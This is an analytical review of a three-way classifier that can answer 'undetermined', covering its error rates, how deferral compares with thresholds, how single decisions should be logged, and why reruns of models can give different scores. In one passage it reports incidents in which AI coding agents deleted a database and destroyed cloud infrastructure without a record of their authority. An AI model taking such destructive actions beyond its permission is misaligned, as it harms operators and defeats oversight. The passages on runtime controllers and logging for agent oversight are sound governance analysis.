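EvaluatorDPT learned from sentence pairs made for natural-language inference, the task of judging whether one text supports another. A pair is labelled YES if the first sentence entails the second, NO if it contradicts it, and TBD if it does neither. For example, "all employees received a 10% raise" supports the claim that salaries increased, so that pair is YES. That a manager approved one new project doesn't establish that the manager approved all of them, so that pair is TBD. Most of the material comes from two public collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, and some comes from research on how people respond to rumours. The training set has about 419,000 examples, including hard cases that Chandrasekaran added to target earlier weaknesses.

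A high TBD score therefore predicts that annotators would call the pair neutral, but it does not mean that a person should review the case.

Annotators also agree least on the neutral label. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) found it to be the most common label among SNLI and MultiNLI pairs with low agreement and the rarest among pairs with perfect agreement. The paper distinguishes annotators who choose neutral because they see no strong reason for either answer from those who see strong reasons for both. These cases call for different remedies, but EvaluatorDPT gives both the same label. Chandrasekaran ran no new study of annotator agreement and relies on the agreement reported for the original collections.

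A model can also learn to recognise how the "undetermined" examples were built. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained fact-checking models on "not enough information" examples in which a placeholder replaced the evidence. Three encoders scored 1.000 on further placeholders and 0.000 on passages that were related to the claim but left it open. The placeholder-trained model recognised none of 54 such passages that human annotators had confirmed as insufficient, and it gave "not enough information" an average probability of 0.013. Training on a balanced mix of examples built in five ways raised recognition to 91.5%.

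The same thing happened to a 7-billion-parameter language model. Without fine-tuning, it recognised 96% of the 54 cases, partly because it overused the "undetermined" label. After fine-tuning on placeholders, it recognised about 1%. If a lender trained its "undetermined" class on files with blank fields, the model could learn to detect blanks but still approve complete files that lack the evidence needed for a decision.

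Most of EvaluatorDPT's neutral pairs consist of two related sentences, so they are closer to the hard passages than to placeholders. However, Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers recovered natural-language inference labels from the second sentence alone, and Chandrasekaran reports no test for this weakness. The final data files also lost the column that identified each row's source, so nobody can follow Qiu and colleagues' recommendation to separate the results by source or by type of "undetermined" example. Chandrasekaran discloses the loss, but it still weakens the traceability claim.

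Results on real-world claims are also a reason for caution. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on the classes for insufficient and conflicting evidence. Those systems also had to find their evidence, so their task was harder than judging a given pair of sentences.

### The results on 44,597 cases

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (how often an answer is right when the model gives it) with recall (how many of the cases that deserve the answer get it):

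F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

EvaluatorDPT's accuracy was 82.6%. Its macro F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the three answers, was 0.8252. The counts below follow from Chandrasekaran's class totals and error audit.

| Correct answer | Model answered yes | Model answered no | Model answered undetermined | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (14,883 cases) | 12,539 | 994 | 1,350 | 0.8314 |
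| No (15,650) | 1,014 | 13,108 | 1,528 | 0.8486 |
| Undetermined (14,064) | 1,729 | 1,143 | 11,192 | 0.7956 |

The model wrongly answered yes or no in 2,872 of the 14,064 undetermined cases (20.4%). It was fairly confident in these answers, with a mean score of about 0.71. The wrong yes answers had a mean score of 0.74 and led the runner-up by 0.54 on average, while the wrong no answers had a mean score of 0.67 and led by 0.41. Many of these wrong answers would therefore pass a threshold just above one half. In one case, the first text called a man named Bauerstein clever and the second called him old. The model answered no with a score of 0.715, although nothing in the first text indicates his age.

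Chandrasekaran lists the model's coverage as 1.00, which counts "undetermined" as an answer. If only the 30,527 yes and no answers count, coverage is 68.5%. The model got 4,880 of those answers wrong, a selective risk of 16.0%, and nearly three fifths of these errors were on undetermined cases. An operator deciding whether to connect the model to real actions needs the 68.5% coverage and the selective risk more than the macro F1.

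Chandrasekaran also tried withholding the least certain 10% of cases, with certainty measured by the top score, by the gap between the top two scores, or by entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly. Macro F1 on the remaining 90% rose to 0.8631, 0.8625 and 0.8624, so the choice of measure hardly mattered, and thresholds still helped a model that had already learned to defer. But the remaining 90% includes cases that the model answered "undetermined", so it decided between 58.5% and 68.5% of all cases.

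### Weak comparisons

The paper compares the model with a forced yes-or-no version, whose macro F1 was only 0.4945. Most of that drop comes from how macro F1 is calculated. The average includes the "undetermined" class, on which a two-answer system always scores zero, so no such system could exceed 0.667. On this test set the maximum is 0.563, because the system must also give a wrong answer to each of the 14,064 undetermined cases. It would reach that score by getting every true yes and no right and answering "no" to all the rest. The comparison shows that a system without deferral fails on cases that require deferral, a result Chandrasekaran guaranteed by making almost a third of the test cases undetermined.

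The forced version was also the same model with its third answer removed. The test didn't include a separately trained yes-or-no model with a threshold for deferring, so it can't show whether learning the third answer works better than thresholding. Chandrasekaran acknowledges the lack of independently trained baselines and of tests in other domains. All the evidence comes from short general-purpose texts, so a lender would need to revalidate and recalibrate the model on its own files.

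For the stability check, Chandrasekaran scored the validation set with three random seeds and got identical macro F1 values. This shows that the scoring is deterministic, which helps anyone who wants to rerun it. It can't show whether a second training run would produce a similar model, and Chandrasekaran doesn't claim that it does.

ECE depends on how the evaluator sorts the scores into bins, so a reviewer needs the bin edges to use an ECE figure. Wider bins can hide errors. If one group of scores is four points too high and an equally large neighbouring group is four points too low, the errors cancel when the groups are merged. The stored report gives a validation ECE of 0.0338, while the script that compares the model with its predecessor gives 0.0413 for the same model and data. That difference of 0.0075 is larger than the improvement Chandrasekaran attributes to a final round of training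 on 323 hard examples, which lowered validation ECE from 0.0461 to 0.0413, measured the same way for both models. Macro F1 on the test set barely changed, from 0.8254 to 0.8252.

### Learned deferral or thresholds alone?

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that EvaluatorDPT lacks, between language models trained to abstain and models that answer everything and have a threshold applied afterwards, at matched coverage.

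Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the system defers 25 of them. If 20 of those 25 answers would have been wrong, 10 errors remain among 75 answers, a selective risk of 13.3%. At this coverage there are only two ways to do better: make fewer mistakes in the first place, or pick the deferrals better. Zhang and colleagues write this as an exact formula:

selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

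Here r₀ is the original model's error rate without deferral (0.30), c is coverage (0.75), and G_dis is the share of deferred cases that the original model would have got wrong (0.80). G_ans is the net number of errors that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered, so it is zero if the answers stay the same.

The test applied the formula to TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. On average across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and 59.5% for a cruder confidence score. TruthRL still had an advantage of about 5 percentage points, which came from better answers.

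Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a threshold on a small separate predictor of correctness. This approach had a selective risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of the improvement came from one reasoning model, and the approach did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two models.

An older result in favour of learned deferral looks similar when split in the same way. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) added a trained abstention class to an image classifier. When each method set aside 10% of the images, its error rate on the rest was 1.93%, compared with 2.89% for a threshold on an ordinary classifier's top score. But its classifier also made fewer errors without deferral, 6.05% against 6.79%. The images set aside contained about 4.3 errors per 100 images classified, compared with about 4.2 for the threshold,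 so most of the advantage came from better classification.

The other argument for thresholds is that they give control over how often a model answers. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than five points. Telling a model its threshold works no better. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, instructed 12 versions of four small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated value. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate slightly, by 0.8 percentage points.

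Moon also trained one model to follow stated thresholds, using examples at 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. A request to keep the reply short raised its answer rate at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. Training on four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order, but the request for brevity still broke the behaviour. This would be a serious problem for an auditor, because the recorded threshold would be correct even though the model wasn't following it.

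EvaluatorDPT largely avoids this problem because it exposes all three scores and an ordinary program applies the thresholds. Its design combines learned deferral with thresholds, and the evidence against putting the threshold inside the model supports that design.

The best argument for learned deferral is that it exposes the model to unresolvable cases during training and gives a more informative reason for the route. A high TBD score suggests that the evidence is insufficient, while high scores for both yes and no suggest that the model can't choose between them, and the operator could store a different reason code for each. General-purpose models have also been poor at recognising such cases unaided. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on questions that included unanswerable and underspecified ones, and found that training for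 reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Training might also do better than it did on Moon's first model, since the same recipe worked better on a second, although with only one training run.

The trained score still needs checking before anyone treats it as a probability. In the related field of learning to defer, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues traced badly calibrated deferral scores to the symmetric loss functions commonly used in training, and proposed an asymmetric one that gives valid estimates (*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, 2023). EvaluatorDPT learns from ordinary labels, so it doesn't have this problem, but its overall ECE doesn't show how well its TBD scores are calibrated.

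The best argument for using thresholds alone is that they don't require "undetermined" labels, which are expensive, disputed and easy to construct badly. One model can serve operators with different tolerances for error, and with a good confidence score its deferrals are about as well chosen as those of a model trained to abstain. But thresholds do require labelled cases from the population they will be used on. When Moon calibrated an external threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the system scored worse at 0.75 than one that never answered.

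For EvaluatorDPT the question is open, and a fairly simple experiment would help settle it. Someone could train the same encoder on only the yes and no examples, set a threshold so that it decides 68.5% of the same test cases, and compare its selective risk with EvaluatorDPT's 16.0%. If the error rates were close, the extra labelling for the third class would be worthwhile only if the reasons it provides for deferring were useful.

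## What must the record of a single decision contain?

However a system arrives at "undetermined", it has to store the reason when it decides, or nobody can find out why later. The record also has to help the reviewer determine which rule applied, whether the system followed it, whether any records are missing and whether the decision was right.

The invented record below is for the loan application that scored 0.72. The applicant asked for €12,000 on 4 March, three days after the lender raised its approval threshold from 0.70 to 0.80. The system deferred the application, and a loan officer later approved it.

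| Field | Entry | Question it answers | Lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number and time | No. 48,213; 4 March, 10:42:07 | Is a record missing? | Gaps in the series go unnoticed |
| Input snapshot | Encrypted copy of the application and credit data, with its hash | What did the system know? | Nobody can recompute the score |
| Default values used | Months with employer: blank, 24 used | Would another document help? | A guess looks like a fact |
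| Model version | Credit model 5.2 | What produced the score? | Nobody can trace an error to a release |
| Unrounded score | 0.719604 | Did the system follow the rule? | Close calls become uncheckable |
| Policy version and thresholds | Version 14: approve at 0.80 or above, refuse below 0.40 | Which rule applied? | The auditor has to guess from the date |
| Checks, in order | Above €50,000: no. Required documents missing: no. At or above 0.80: no. Below 0.40: no | Did any other reason apply? | One reason hides the others |
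| Route and reason code | Defer; SCORE_BETWEEN_THRESHOLDS | Why didn't the system decide? | The applicant gets a generic answer |
| What the officer saw | Full file, the score, and a note that one value was a default | Could the officer judge independently? | A real review looks like a rubber stamp |
| What the officer did | Asked for an employer's letter on 5 March; approved on 9 March; "nine years in the same job" | Who decided, and why? | Nobody can question the final decision |
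| Outcome | Added later in a linked record | Was the decision right? | The lender can't learn from the case |

The record should keep every digit of the score because rounding can make a correct decision look like a breach. Suppose another application scores 0.7996 and the system correctly defers it. A log that keeps two decimals shows a deferral at 0.80, where the rule requires approval, so the auditor would report an error that never happened. If the program rounds the score before comparing it with the threshold, the record should also include the rounded score, because it determined the route.

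The default value matters even more here. The applicant left "months with current employer" blank, and the program filled in 24, as it does for everyone who skips the question. If the model would have returned 0.83 with the true figure of 108 months, a letter confirming that figure would have been enough for automatic approval. A record that stores only the completed inputs would show 24 months as if the applicant had written it.

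### A copy of the inputs or only a hash?

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. It takes up almost no space, but it is only useful to someone who has a copy of the file to check against it.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital software that checks the actions an AI assistant proposes for patients, such as referring one to a nursing facility. Its example record contains a hash of the patient data and pointers to where the data came from. One pointer is a query for the patient's most recent creatinine result, which may return a newer result if it is run again a week later. Anyone checking the hash could tell that the data had changed, but they could not recover the value the system used unless the hospital had also kept a copy.

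A lender that wants outsiders to check scores has to keep the inputs themselves, or at least be certain it can retrieve them unchanged.

### Reason codes that point to a remedy

In the ClinGuard example, the assistant proposes sending a referral for a patient whose file lacks a required pre-admission screening form (PASRR). The record gives the policy and its version, the result (a failure), and the reason code MISSING_PASRR_DOCUMENT. The verdict is "revise", with an instruction to attach the form and run the check again. The record also lists two nursing facilities that the system rejected, one because nobody had verified its capabilities and the other because it was outside the patient's insurance network. It shows that a case manager still has to sign off.

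The lender's code, SCORE_BETWEEN_THRESHOLDS, is accurate but much less helpful. An auditor can use it to identify which branch the program took, but an applicant learns almost nothing from it. If the lender had a separate code for scores between the thresholds that rely on a default value, it could ask the applicant for the missing figure in its letter.

ClinGuard runs five groups of checks in sequence and stops at the first group that fails, so its record can't show whether a later group would have failed. A hospital could attach a missing form and then learn of a second problem. The lender can avoid this by running every check and storing every result, even if the first failure alone determines the route.

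A system can also verify part of its record before it acts. Wu and colleagues tested this by altering proposals to cite an invented policy identifier or an out-of-date hash of the patient data, among other faults. On synthetic patients, the checks caught 99–100% of these two kinds of fault, but the faults were derived from the checks' own specification. None of the transactions in the load and fault tests reached approval, partly because the data lacked required forms, and nobody has yet used the system in live care.

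### The Decision Event Schema

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) provides a more general template, the Decision Event Schema. It divides the record of a decision into six groups of fields and links each group to a way such evidence tends to decay.

| Field group | What it holds | How the evidence decays |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs with their sources and versions; software configuration | Stored inputs no longer match what the system used |
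| Decision logic | Rules evaluated, model, confidence, output | The description drifts away from the live program |
| Decision boundary | Other systems that supplied or will use the decision | New connections go unrecorded |
| Quality indicators | Confidence, last calibration date, completeness and age of the data | Staff stop maintaining the measures under pressure |
| Human override | Who intervened, what changed, why, and how long it took | Overrides become routine and nobody examines them |
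| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, cryptographic link to the previous record | Outcomes arrive long after the decision |

Solozobov surveyed more than 25 existing formats and concluded that none covers all four of model outputs, policy rules, links between systems and human oversight. The closest was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine for evaluating policy rules. It stores an identifier, the time, the policy version, the input and the result, but nothing about a model's confidence or a human override. The survey is useful as an overview of existing formats, but it is weaker evidence that Solozobov's own schema is better, because Solozobov chose the criteria and designed the schema to meet them.

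The schema comes in three tiers, so that an operator can store less about routine decisions. Solozobov estimates 200–500 bytes for a lightweight record, 2–5 kilobytes for a "sampled" one with context and abbreviated logic, and 5–20 kilobytes for a full one. Ten fields are compulsory in every tier:

- the schema version, decision identifier and type of decision;
- the type of logic, the output and whether a human overrode it;
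- the time, sequence number, link to the previous record and tier.

The list doesn't include the score, the policy version or the inputs, so a lender could keep valid lightweight records and still be unable to show that it followed its rule.

The tiers can also leave too little detail about one important kind of error. An operator would keep fuller records for decisions with low confidence or high risk, so an unfamiliar case with a misleadingly high score, such as the royalty earner's 0.95, could get the thinnest record. Solozobov recommends at least the middle tier for every decision by a system that EU law classes as high-risk, and that is a better default for a lender too.

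### A rule followed and a decision worth defending

A second paper by Solozobov, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), gives a fraud-detection example in which a high score means a high risk of fraud. A payment scores 0.72, just under the review threshold of 0.75, so it goes through without review. It later turns out to be fraudulent.

The score and the threshold are enough to show that the system followed its rule. Solozobov calls this "compliance evidence", meaning evidence that someone followed a procedure. An investigator will also ask whether the model should have scored the payment higher, and whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that type of payment. Those questions call for governance evidence, which lets someone judge whether the decision process was adequate to the risk. Governance evidence has to date from the time of the decision, because an explanation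 written after the fraud came to light could be a rationalisation.

The example also shows a gap in the schema. Solozobov says the record must capture the threshold, but the published field list has no dedicated field for its value. The list does have a field for breached thresholds, but it would be empty here because a score of 0.72 didn't breach 0.75. The investigator would have to look up the threshold in the archived text of the rule. The list also lacks dedicated fields for the default values used and for what the human reviewer saw. The schema allows extensions, so an operator can add all three fields.

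A record can mislead even when every field is filled. Solozobov describes a payment that would score 0.85 on correct data but scores 0.62 because a table is out of date. The payment passes, and its record looks exactly like that of a harmless payment. The record accurately shows the data the system used, but that data was wrong. Storing the age of the data helps if the age is available to the system. To find an error in data that looks fresh, someone has to compare the record with the original source.

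No single record holds everything needed to judge a decision, so a reviewer should be able to use the recorded policy version to find the file that justifies the 0.80 threshold.

### What different systems record by design

Solozobov also rated four types of system on how many of the six field groups they fill without extra logging. The last column of the table shows the ratings with half credit for groups that extra logging could fill.

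| Type of system | Groups filled by design | Share with half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 5 of 6 | 0.92 |
| Model combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.75 |
| Model with human oversight | 1 of 6 | 0.58 |
| Several AI agents that delegate work | 0 of 6 | 0.17 |

The lender's system combines a model with rules. By this account, it produces evidence of its logic, thresholds and escalations as it normally runs, but needs extra logging for the origin of its inputs, the quality of its scores and a verifiable order of events. A model with human oversight rates lower because people decide for themselves when to step in, whereas a rule leaves a record of the condition that triggered it.

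The 24 ratings are one author's analysis. Solozobov assigned them by reasoning about how each type of system works and leaves empirical tests to future work. The four types stay in the same order when the scoring changes, but the gaps between their scores do not stay the same. The score for a model with human oversight rises from 0.17 to 0.58, so "one of six" can't be taken as the share of evidence that such a system can provide.

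The zero for agents applies to systems in which one AI agent splits up a goal and delegates the parts to others, which may delegate again. These systems have no single moment of decision to record, and the instructions that authorised each step often disappear when the task ends. Solozobov excludes simpler agents with fixed tools and fixed patterns of delegation.

*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) covers three incidents from 2025 and 2026 that support the worry about authority. They involved the coding tools Replit, Cursor and Claude Code, and the damage included a deleted database and destroyed cloud infrastructure. The paper reports that the destructive action was documented in each case, but no single record showed under what authority the agent took it.

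Still, it seems fairer to conclude from the zero that agents rarely produce this evidence today than that they can't. Solozobov rates human override "unfillable" for agents, and defines that term as unrecoverable whatever logging an operator adds. But the same paper proposes extra logging that would raise the rating to "partially fillable", at least where every agent cooperates.

### Six questions for a log

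*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) compares two kinds of decision record by asking which of six questions an auditor could answer from each alone. The first is a "decision artifact", in which the Brain API prototype stores its choice. The prototype receives a goal, removes the options that break a policy, ranks the rest and picks one. The second is the ordinary log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects proposed changes to a computing cluster one at a time.

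| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | yes | yes |
| Which option served it? | yes | no |
| What else did the system consider? | yes | no |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | yes | yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | yes | no |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again? | yes | no |

The artifact contained the information to answer all six questions, and the log contained enough for two. But Chernov chose the questions, and three of the four that couldn't be answered from the log concern a choice among options. An admission controller receives only one proposal at a time, so it has no alternatives to record.

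The score of the prototype's own record depends heavily on the choice of questions. Chernov defines seven things that a decision artifact should contain. The record in the published example holds three in full and three in part, and leaves out the snapshot of circumstances at the time of the decision. The policy version appears only inside the text that explains a violation. The record still scores six out of six because no question covers the circumstances or which version of the rule applied, though the lender's auditor would ask about the version first.

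The result was strongest for the last question. Using only the artifact, Chernov derived the same choice in all 10 decisions by taking the highest-ranked option that had passed the policies. This shows that the choice follows from the recorded rankings and policy results, but not that those results were correct.

The comparison suggests that, if the lender could have offered €8,000 instead of €12,000, its record should also show whether the system evaluated the lower amount and why it didn't offer it.

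### What the officer saw and did

Suppose two loan officers each approve a deferred application. One reads the bank statements, notices the default value and asks for an employer's letter. The other sees "72% likely to repay" on the screen and clicks "approve" after 20 seconds. A log of inputs, outputs and times could describe both cases as "deferred by system, approved by officer".

The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* calls this missing information the interaction-trace gap. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible, from oversight that nobody really exercises, or from mistakes that nobody repairs, and that logs of system events miss all of these. It proposes recording six things, which at the lender would look roughly like this:

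- **Transfers of authority:** the moment when responsibility passes from the system to the officer.
- **Declared and observed role:** whether a model that is supposed to advise is in practice deciding.
- **Oversight checkpoints:** where the officer had to stop and check something.
- **Repair episodes:** the discovery and correction of the 24-month default.
- **Grounding signals:** signs that the officer and the system had the same understanding of the case.
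- **Final ownership:** the person who answers for the decision.

The second item needs many records, because a single approval can't show that officers follow the model every time. The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The paper argues for a design, and its examples don't test whether auditors find more problems when records include the extra fields.

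Common lists of required fields leave this gap. The compliance checker in *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) checks for a system identifier, time, input reference, output, operator identifier and risk flags. A security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the result. A record with either set of fields would show that the second officer approved the loan, but not how. The law doesn't settle this either, since the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out what logs are for but leaves most of the format open. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet a recording duty and still be useless as evidence that effective oversight was possible.

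The logging platform in *Traccia* (2026) stores the reviewer's identity, decision and comments. The lender would still need to store what was on the officer's screen: which documents the officer opened, whether the score was visible from the start, and whether the screen marked the default value.

The Decision Event Schema records deferred cases well, because it requires a name (or pseudonym) and a reason whenever a human makes the decision. It does less well when an officer spot-checks an automatic approval and agrees with it, because the compulsory field can then read "no override", as it would if nobody had looked. Solozobov acknowledges that the schema doesn't measure whether oversight was meaningful, and suggests that a very short time before an override may be a sign of rubber-stamping.

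### Cost

Storage is little obstacle to keeping full records for a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. At 20 kilobytes each, the records take up 240 megabytes a year. Storage is a serious problem for very fast systems. Solozobov puts the limit for full records at about 100,000 decisions a second. At 5–20 kilobytes each, that rate would produce roughly 43–173 terabytes a day. The limit is an estimate from other systems' benchmarks, and nobody has measured the schema itself.

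Wu and colleagues found that checking and recording in ClinGuard took a median of about a tenth of a second, less than 1% of the time of each transaction. The percentage is low because the language model took around 25 seconds. With a credit model that answers in a few milliseconds, the same tenth of a second would be most of the total time, although still too short for a loan applicant to notice.

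The larger burden is people's time. If an officer spends two extra minutes documenting each of 250 deferred applications a month, that adds more than eight hours of work. Officers in a hurry will fill the field with "reviewed, OK", which explains nothing. Solozobov concedes that the schema can decay into this kind of box-ticking. Automatically recording which documents the officer opened and what the screen showed would save time, because the officer would only have to write the reason.

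### Privacy and erasure

A good decision record contains detailed information about an applicant's finances, and sometimes about an employee's working habits. To protect this information, Solozobov proposes storing hashes in place of personal data, using pseudonyms for reviewers, keeping personal data out of unalterable logs, and encrypting each person's data with a separate key.

A plain hash gives little protection to an input that has few possible values. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone who has the hash of one can hash every date and find the match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this. As with the creatinine result, an auditor can't read the input from its hash. Where auditors must be able to read the data, Solozobov recommends encryption, with a third party holding the keys.

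Separate keys also let the lender erase one person's data by destroying that applicant's key. The data becomes unreadable, but the encrypted text and the links between records stay intact. The auditor can still confirm that the system compared 0.719604 with 0.80 and deferred, if the lender stored those fields unencrypted. However, nobody can check any longer whether 0.719604 was the right score for that application. Solozobov accepts that these measures reduce the conflict between evidence and privacy but do not remove it.

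Recording who reviewed a decision can conflict with data privacy. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system tracked use by client organisation and couldn't identify the individual who had overseen a result. Fixing this would have meant changing how users log in and how the system stores its logs, and might have created such a conflict. A lender could store a pseudonym for each officer and keep the list of names separately. An auditor could then see that one officer had approved 300 files in 20 seconds each, but would have to give a reason before learning the officer's name.

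## Can a past decision be replayed, and can its inference be inspected?

An auditor who holds the record of application 48,213, which scored 0.719604 and went to a loan officer, can replay the decision in three ways. The auditor can apply the stored rule to the stored score again, rerun the model on the stored application, or apply a different rule to the stored score. People call all three "replay", although each requires different material and proves something different.

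| Replay | What the auditor needs | What it shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the route | The score, the rule's other inputs and the exact policy version | Whether the recorded route follows from the recorded score | Whether the model produced that score |
| Rerun the model | The input, the exact model, its software and its settings | Whether the model gives about this score on this input | Whether the input was true and the score sensible |
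| Apply another rule | Stored values for everything the new rule uses | Which cases would have taken another route | What the officer would have decided, and whether the applicant would have repaid |

### Recomputing the route

Putting 0.719604 through version 14 of the lender's rule gives "defer" every time. The auditor needs every other value the rule used, such as the loan amount, and the rule itself as executable code, because programmers can interpret the same printed rule differently.

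Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe a controller that rules on actions proposed by AI agents, such as paying an insurance claim. It keeps an ordered log of facts, approvals and rule changes, and its rules never call a model. Any assessment by a model or a person must be recorded in the log as a value before the rules can use it. They prove that the controller always returns the same ruling for the same log, action, stored values and rule versions. It follows that anyone can reconstruct a past ruling without the agent or the model (Proposition 1).

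The proposition assumes that the log, the initial state of the case, the stored values and every version of the rules remain unchanged and available. The proof is then almost immediate, because a fixed program with fixed inputs gives a fixed output. Making the assumption true is harder and requires protection against tampering. The proof also does not establish that the inputs were correct. Bhadane and colleagues note that if a parser misreads a loss amount, the controller will produce a "reproducibly wrong decision".

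An auditor also has to choose which moment to replay. In one of their examples, an agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim at $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before payment. Replaying the decision as of the approval gives "allow", while replaying it as of the payment gives "escalate". The controller therefore marks an approval as stale when a value behind it changes, and checks again before payment.

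In 42 scripted cases, the controller held back 14 of 15 actions whose approvals had gone stale and reversed the effect of the other one. A comparison system that never rechecked approvals caught none of them. The controller also required more human review, sending 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, against 5 for the comparison system. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and chose a comparison system that was bound to fail, so the test mainly shows that the controller follows its specification.

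### Why the same model can give another score

If the auditor reruns the lender's model on the stored application, the new score may be 0.7193. With a language model, one possible reason is sampling, because these models normally pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute. An operator can turn sampling off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, but the probabilities themselves can still vary.

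The results vary because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order of the additions changes mainly because of batching. A server processes requests that arrive together as a group, and the size of the group affects the order. An applicant's score can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are applying at that moment. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results however often it runs, which is evidence against the common explanation that the processor cores of a graphics chip (GPU) cause the problem by finishing in an unpredictable order.

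The model may also have changed. A provider can replace the weights, compress them or update the software without changing the model's name, so the name "Credit model 5.2" identifies the model only if the lender has also stored a hash of its files. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of services that departed from their specifications. When some companies served the Kimi K2 model, its tool use was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version, on a coarse measure. A fault that stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens went undetected for weeks.

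### How many routes can change

Suppose a rerun gives scores that differ from the stored ones by up to 0.001. Only applications with stored scores within 0.001 of a threshold, a band 0.002 wide, can then change route. If the density of scores near the threshold is 0.8, the band contains 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0016 of all applications, or 1,600 in a million. The lender's other threshold has its own band.

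Fewer than 1,600 cases will change route on any one rerun. If the differences are spread evenly between −0.001 and +0.001, about a quarter of the cases in the band change route, or 400 in a million. An application that scored 0.7996, which the system correctly deferred, would score 0.80 or higher on 30% of reruns. Application 48,213 is 0.08 below the threshold, so differences this small cannot change its route.

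*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives the same relationship for compressed models. When the noise is small, the share of changed decisions is proportional to the density of near-ties times the size of the noise. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests a similar formula on reward models, which score the answers of other models. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions were within two noise units of a tie. The formula was much less accurate for some language models acting as judges. In one setting it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. A lender should therefore measure its own model's variation before relying on the formula.

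The position of the threshold also affects how reliably a decision can be replayed. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated runs of several language models 50 times and found that probabilities varied most between 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. With two possible answers, a small disturbance in the model's raw output changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.16 at a score of 0.80 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so the same disturbance moves the score about 16 times as far at 0.80 as at 0.99.

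Deferral makes these changes less harmful. With a single threshold, a difference of 0.001 could turn an approval into a refusal, but with thresholds at 0.80 and 0.40 it can turn an approval only into a review.

### What reruns have shown

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports the measurements closest to the lender's situation. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose one answer from a fixed list, and counted how many of 2,400 decisions changed when they altered one part of the setup. The two models' sizes are given in billions of parameters.

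| What changed | Decisions changed, 9B model | Decisions changed, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp server | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM server, three number formats | 0, 5 and 20 | 4, 0 and 22 |
| Different serving software | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Groups of eight requests instead of one | 8 | 15 |
| Different low-level routine (kernel) | 10 | 14 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
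| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

The worst restart changed 0.92% of decisions, far more than in the worked example, although the model files and settings were the same. The kernel is easy to overlook because the software selected it based on which packages were installed, and the version tested didn't report which kernel it used. A lender that wants to rerun a model later should record the model's name, the number format, the serving software and its version, the kernel and the batch size.

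The llama.cpp server reproduced every result exactly, probably because it handled one request at a time, though Blagojevich and Sunderland did not confirm the cause. All their figures come from one device and one family of models, with only two or three server starts per setup.

They also show why a lender shouldn't approve a cheaper version of a model on accuracy alone. One 4-bit version of the 27B model changed 1,000 of 31,275 answers. It made 436 decisions worse and 430 better, a net loss of only six correct answers, but hundreds of applicants would have received a different decision.

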